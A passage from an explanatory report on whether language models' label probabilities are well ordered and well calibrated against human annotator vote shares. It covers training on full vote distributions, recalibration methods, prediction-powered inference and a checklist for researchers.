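On UNLI, the trained model ranks the pairs better than either prompted model. The comparison does not include Qwen2.5-14B before training, so it does not isolate the effect of training, but a 14-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to beat GPT-4o by this much without that training. On Circa, however, the model trained on human ratings did much worse than both prompted models until Wang and colleagues added the ranked pairs.

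These results concern only order. For label probabilities, the ranked pairs are promising because they don't require precise vote shares. A few votes may be enough to tell which of two labels is more common for a text, even if both shares remain very uncertain.

### Training on the full human distribution

In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B directly on annotators' vote shares. The model stated a probability for every label, and they used reinforcement learning to reward distributions close to the annotators'. For comparison, they trained the same model to put a high probability on the majority label. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distances on ChaosNLI (lower is better).

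| Training | Distance from human distribution | Top label matches majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Full distribution | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels improved the model's choice of the top label but moved its probabilities further from the shares of people who chose each label. Training on full distributions improved both the top choice and the probabilities. Flattening a distribution never changes which label comes first, so the gain in accuracy means that training did more than make the model's estimates less extreme. The gain shows that the model orders the labels for each text better, but not whether it better ranks different texts by how many people would choose a given label.

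Wu and colleagues attribute a small part of the improvement to larger rewards for texts with more disagreement. This is doubtful, because their algorithm then rescales the rewards for each text by their standard deviation, which cancels almost all of the extra weight. The distance was 0.192 without the weighting and 0.181 with it, a difference that may come from chance variation between training runs.

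*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on ranking across texts. They trained small classifiers on fixed numerical representations of texts or images, using either the majority label or the full distribution of annotators' labels. On ChaosNLI, training on the full distribution raised the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement from 0.13 to 0.28, so the classifier got better at recognizing which texts divide people but was still poor at it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the human distribution fell by 13%. The abstract reports an average reduction of 32% over three datasets, but the average calculated from the paper's results is about 20%.

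Training on vote shares can do more than discourage extreme probabilities, which would be a simpler explanation for such gains. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared models trained on human distributions with models trained with label smoothing, which mixes each majority label with equal probabilities for all labels and so reduces confidence without indicating which texts are ambiguous. The models trained on human distributions came closer to the human votes on texts with low, medium and high disagreement alike, so they must have learned something about individual texts.

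*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that for tasks in which people give ratings on a scale, training on all the ratings improves calibration and greatly reduces the need for later recalibration. Predictive performance stayed competitive or improved. The evidence of a benefit is therefore clearer for calibration than for ranking.

Correcting the order of a model's estimates also seems to require more votes per text than correcting their scale. In the study of annotation saturation, about ten annotators per text were enough for 87% to 95% of the possible reduction in distance from the human distribution, but learning to rank texts by how much people disagree took about 20 to 50. GoEmotions has only three to five raters per comment, so training on its vote shares would probably correct scale sooner than order.

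## Which error matters for which use

Not every use of a model's estimates needs both the right order and the right scale. The table lists four common uses and the errors that harm each.

| Use | Ranking errors | Calibration errors | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest label for one text | Harmful if the wrong label comes first | Harmless if they affect all labels alike | Average human share of the labels the model puts first |
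| Ordering many texts by how likely one label is | Harmful | Harmless if they affect all texts alike | Rank correlation across texts for that label |
| Estimating how common a label is | Harmless | Harmful if the estimates are too high or too low on average | Average difference from the human shares in a random sample |
| Using the label as the outcome in a later statistical analysis | Reduce precision | Can bias the result unless human labels correct it | Average difference within each group in the comparison |

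### Choosing a label for one text

Only the top label matters for this use, so the order of the other labels is irrelevant. The scale of the probabilities doesn't matter either, unless the model favors some labels over others. For example, if GPT-5.4-mini's excess of 18 percentage points for disapproval were the same on every comment, it would choose disapproval over neutral even where neutral led by 17 points among human raters.

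The usual check is how often the model's top label matches the most common human label. In Wang and Li's dataset of news sentences, which people had labelled as factual, mixed or opinion, three models matched it 63% to 71% of the time. This measure counts every mismatch equally, so choosing a label that 49% of people chose over one that 51% chose, which hardly matters, counts as much as choosing a 5% label over a 90% one, which is a serious mistake. A better measure is the average share of people who chose the model's label, compared with the average share who chose the most common label.

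### Ordering texts and estimating a base rate

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 comments and wants to find the sad ones and estimate what share are sad. The comments fall into three groups.

| Number of comments | Human share for sadness | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 700 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.24 |

The model orders the groups perfectly, so the 100 comments with the highest estimates are the right ones to read. But it estimates the base rate of sadness at 24%, when the true rate is 8.7%. A model that answered 0.087 for every comment would get the base rate right but would not help find sad comments.

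Comparing two populations does not cancel the error. Suppose a second forum has 200, 200 and 600 comments in the three groups. Its true base rate is 14.6%, and the model's estimate is 32%. Sadness is 1.7 times as common there as in the first forum, but only 1.3 times as common according to the estimates. Subtracting the first forum's average error of 15.3 points gives 16.7% for the second, which is still too high. A mapping that turns 0.90 into 0.60, 0.40 into 0.10 and 0.10 into 0.01 corrects both forums, because each estimate corresponds to the same human share in both.

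### When scale was the larger problem

Language models showed this pattern of good ranking and poor calibration in an early test on US census data. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 16 models ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated each estimate from the model's token probabilities and tested the estimates on 160,000 people. A well-calibrated estimate should match the share of similar people who earn more than $50,000, even though each person has a single income rather than a distribution of votes.

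The table shows some of the models, all long superseded, and two conventional methods that Cruz and colleagues trained on data from 1.5 million people. AUROC measures only the order of the estimates. The last two columns show accuracy when the cut-off for predicting a high income was 0.5 and when Cruz and colleagues chose it using 100 people with known incomes.

| Model | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | Accuracy, fitted cut-off |
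|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.74 | – |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.82 | – |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression, but all were much worse calibrated. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B predicted a high income for everyone, which was correct for 37% of people. Its calibration error of 0.61 implies an average estimate of about 0.98, so a researcher who averaged its estimates would have concluded that nearly everyone earned more than $50,000.

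Changing the cut-off raised Gemma 7B's accuracy from 37% to 75%, but only 12 points of that gain come from useful information in the model. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 63% of the time, the same accuracy that Gemma 2B achieved with its fitted cut-off.

A single rescaling would not have corrected every model. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. As with pooled texts, this calibration error within each group becomes a ranking error when a researcher ranks both groups together.

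How the models were asked also contributed to their poor calibration. The published version of *Evaluating language models as risk scores* adds an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were substantially better calibrated when they stated the probability in words.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems on a wider range of data. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, they tested four models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, including medical and financial ones. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24. On many tasks, its estimates were consistently too high or too low, which makes an estimated base rate wrong but is easy to correct with a few labels.

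GPT-4o-mini ranked examples well on some tasks, with an AUROC above 0.9, but no better than chance on others. Only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. So a researcher who has checked a model's estimates for one label can't assume that its estimates for another label in the same dataset are equally good.

### Using probabilities in a later analysis

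Researchers often label texts to answer another question, such as whether opinion is more common in some news outlets than in others. Errors that are unrelated to the outlet mostly add noise to the comparison. But if a model overestimates opinion more for one outlet than for another, the comparison is biased, and adding more texts does not remove the bias.

Replacing human labels with a model's scores can change a study's result considerably. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had GPT-5-nano score about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes according to whether they favored tighter or looser monetary policy, then measured how strongly this stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's scores. Keeping only the sentences on which the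 model reported a confidence above 90 lowered it further, to 0.0261.

Wang and colleagues attribute the further drop to miscalibrated confidence. But the filter also changed which sentences they analyzed, and they did not recalculate the human result for the remaining sentences. The confidence here is the model's estimate of the chance that its score is close to the human one, not a label probability.

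A random sample of human labels can remove the bias. For a base rate, the corrected estimate is

average model estimate over all texts + average of (human label − model estimate) over the labelled texts

In the sadness example, the first average is 0.24 and the second would be about −0.153, so their sum would be about 0.087. Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference, and similar corrections work for regression slopes.

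With this correction, a poor model no longer biases the result, but it affects the precision. Let Y be the human label, M the model's estimate, n the number of labelled texts and ρ their share of all texts. van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for large samples that amounts to

variance = [ρ × Var(Y) + (1 − ρ) × Var(Y − M)] / n

Using the human labels alone gives a variance of Var(Y) / n, so the model helps only if Y − M varies less than Y.

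This formula also shows how poor ordering affects the number of human labels needed. After the best linear rescaling of the estimates, Var(Y − M) is (1 − r²) × Var(Y), where r is the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the human labels. When the labelled texts are a small part of the whole, the model reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.3 saves 9%. With poor ordering, the result remains valid, but the researcher needs almost as many human labels as without the model.

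Poor scale can do more harm than poor ordering if nobody corrects it. The calibration slope is the slope of the line that predicts human labels (Y) from the model's estimates (M). When it is below 0.5, Var(Y − M) exceeds Var(Y), and using the raw estimates gives a less precise result than ignoring the model.

van der Laan and van der Laan observed an extreme case of this when they used scores from automatic evaluators to estimate how often AI models' responses win human comparisons, and how often the first of two responses is the correct one. The table shows the mean squared error with 100 human labels.

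| What they estimated | Human labels alone | With raw scores | With linearly rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human comparisons won | 0.00143 | 0.440 | 0.00139 |
| Share of pairs with the correct response first | 0.00201 | 0.353 | 0.00181 |

The raw scores made the error hundreds of times larger. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and could not increase the error that much, so some evaluators' scores must have gone far outside that range. After rescaling, the scores reduced the error, but only by 2.4% and 9.8% compared with human labels alone, and by 2.6% and 10.5% with 400 labels.

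The best rescaling method depends on the number of labels. With a large sample, isotonic regression is at least as precise as any other order-preserving mapping. But in simulations with 20 labels, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value just 81% to 87% of the time. A straight line has only two numbers to estimate and is more stable in small samples.

Recalibration can also leave almost no differences between estimates. When Wang and colleagues recalibrated models' confidence on nine datasets, most methods moved nearly all the values close to the average rate of correct answers. Judging by their Brier scores, the confidence probably contained little information in the first place. They instead blame the methods for destroying information and prefer temperature scaling, which kept the values further apart. But for GPT-5-mini, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score only from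 0.485 to 0.249, about the same as always answering 0.5, which would score 0.25. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, lowered it to 0.157.

### Keeping the full probabilities

Even badly scaled probabilities can be more useful than a single label after they are corrected with human labels. Wang and Li tested this with three models on news sentences, social media comments and reports of protests. They compared regressions that used each model's full list of probabilities with regressions that used only its top label. To measure the error, they drew a small sample of human labels 2,000 times and compared each result with the result from all the human labels.

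The full probabilities gave a smaller error in all nine combinations of model and dataset with correction, but in only five without it. The error fell by 3% to 21% when the correction used the probabilities directly, and by 0.6% to 4% when a small regression model first learned to predict the human labels from the model's output.

With the second method, the full probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision by 6% to 12% on news and 7% to 11% on protests, at the small sample sizes that Wang and Li highlight. On hate speech in social media comments, the reduction ranged from 0% to 6%. With 30 labelled comments, the full probabilities did worse than the top label for two of the three models.

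A simulation by Wang and Li separates the effects of random errors from those of errors related to the groups being compared. The table shows the typical error of the regression slopes, in percentage points, with 500 human labels. Agreement is how often the model's top label matches the one people are most likely to choose.

| Model's errors | Agreement | No correction | Corrected | Human labels alone |
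|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 2.34 | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Related to the groups | 60% | 16.54 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Random | 80% | 0.70 | 3.69 | 3.75 |
| Related to the groups | 80% | 7.41 | 3.67 | 3.75 |

When agreement is 60% and errors are random, the corrected model adds almost nothing to the human labels, but it does no harm. The gains are small even at 80% agreement, partly because people in this simulation are divided on most texts. On those texts, even a perfect label probability predicts a single person's vote poorly, and it would lower the error only to about 3.64.

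The table also shows that when the model's errors are random, correction makes the result less accurate, because it adds the noise of 500 human votes. The same happened with the real protest reports, where the uncorrected probabilities had errors of 3.5 to 4.1 points and the corrected ones 4.1 to 4.5. But a researcher can't tell a harmless error from one that shifts a slope by 16 points without some human labels, so skipping the correction is risky.

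### Scoring summaries of students

Sometimes there are no human shares to check against. Woodrow and Piech tried their method on summaries of what 100 students in an online programming course understood, with each summary as the text and a program the student wrote as the label. There are unlimited possible programs, and each student writes a given program once, so nobody can count how often it occurs.

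An expert teacher wrote a summary of each student from four consecutive versions of the student's code. Woodrow and Piech compared each summary with a generic one that could describe anyone. For each program, they asked a model how likely it was that the summarized student wrote it, using a list of other programs and the OTHER option. A useful summary should make the student's real program seem more likely.

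| Method | Expert summary scored higher, same programs | Expert summary scored higher, later programs |
|---|---|---|
| List with OTHER | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| Closed-set prompt | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM (8B model) | 27.3% | 18.4% |

The first column uses the programs the teacher had seen, and the second uses later ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the results for the OTHER prompt are clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The test depends only on whether two estimates are in the right order. Both estimates are for the same program, so the program's base rate cancels out, as does any calibration error that affects both summaries in the same way.

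The results support using the method to tell a specific summary from an empty one. They do not show that the probabilities are accurate, or that the method can tell a good summary from a slightly better one. Woodrow and Piech call the study a proof of concept and leave the comparison of AI-written summaries to later work.

It is also unclear whether the scores reflect information about the particular student. GEM chose the generic summary so often that reversing its choices would have been right for about 82% of the later programs, more than the 73.5% for the OTHER prompt. A method can score well by responding to some general difference between the two kinds of summary, such as length. A stricter test would compare each expert summary with one that the same teacher wrote about another student. Passing that test would still not prove that a summary describes the student's understanding correctly,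 because a habit such as naming variables unusually could also identify the student's work.

### Deciding what to do next

The following steps assume that a researcher can get human votes on at least a small random sample of the texts. The sample should come from the same population as the texts in the final analysis.

1. **Decide what the estimates have to get right.** If the goal is only a base rate, skip to step 4. If there are only a few dozen possible labels and enough votes to count them precisely, use the count and stop.
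2. **Check the order.** Compare labels within each text if the goal is to choose a label, and compare texts for the same label if the goal is to rank texts. Allow for noise in the votes before blaming the model.
3. **If the order is poor, change the prompt.** List all the labels if there are few of them, or add the OTHER option if there are many. If the goal is PMI, also try a grounded base-rate prompt. Compare prompts on the same texts. If none of them helps, collect enough votes to train a model, or stop using the estimates for ranking.
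4. **If the use depends on the actual percentages, recalibrate.** Fit a straight line if there are few labels and isotonic regression if there are many, and test the result on other texts. Check each group in the analysis separately.
5. **Check whether the recalibrated estimates still differ from text to text.** If they are all close to the base rate, the model adds little, and more recalibration will not help.
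6. **For a base rate or a later analysis, keep the human labels in the calculation.** Compare the confidence interval with the one from human labels alone. If the model doesn't make it narrower, leave the model out and spend the money on more labels.
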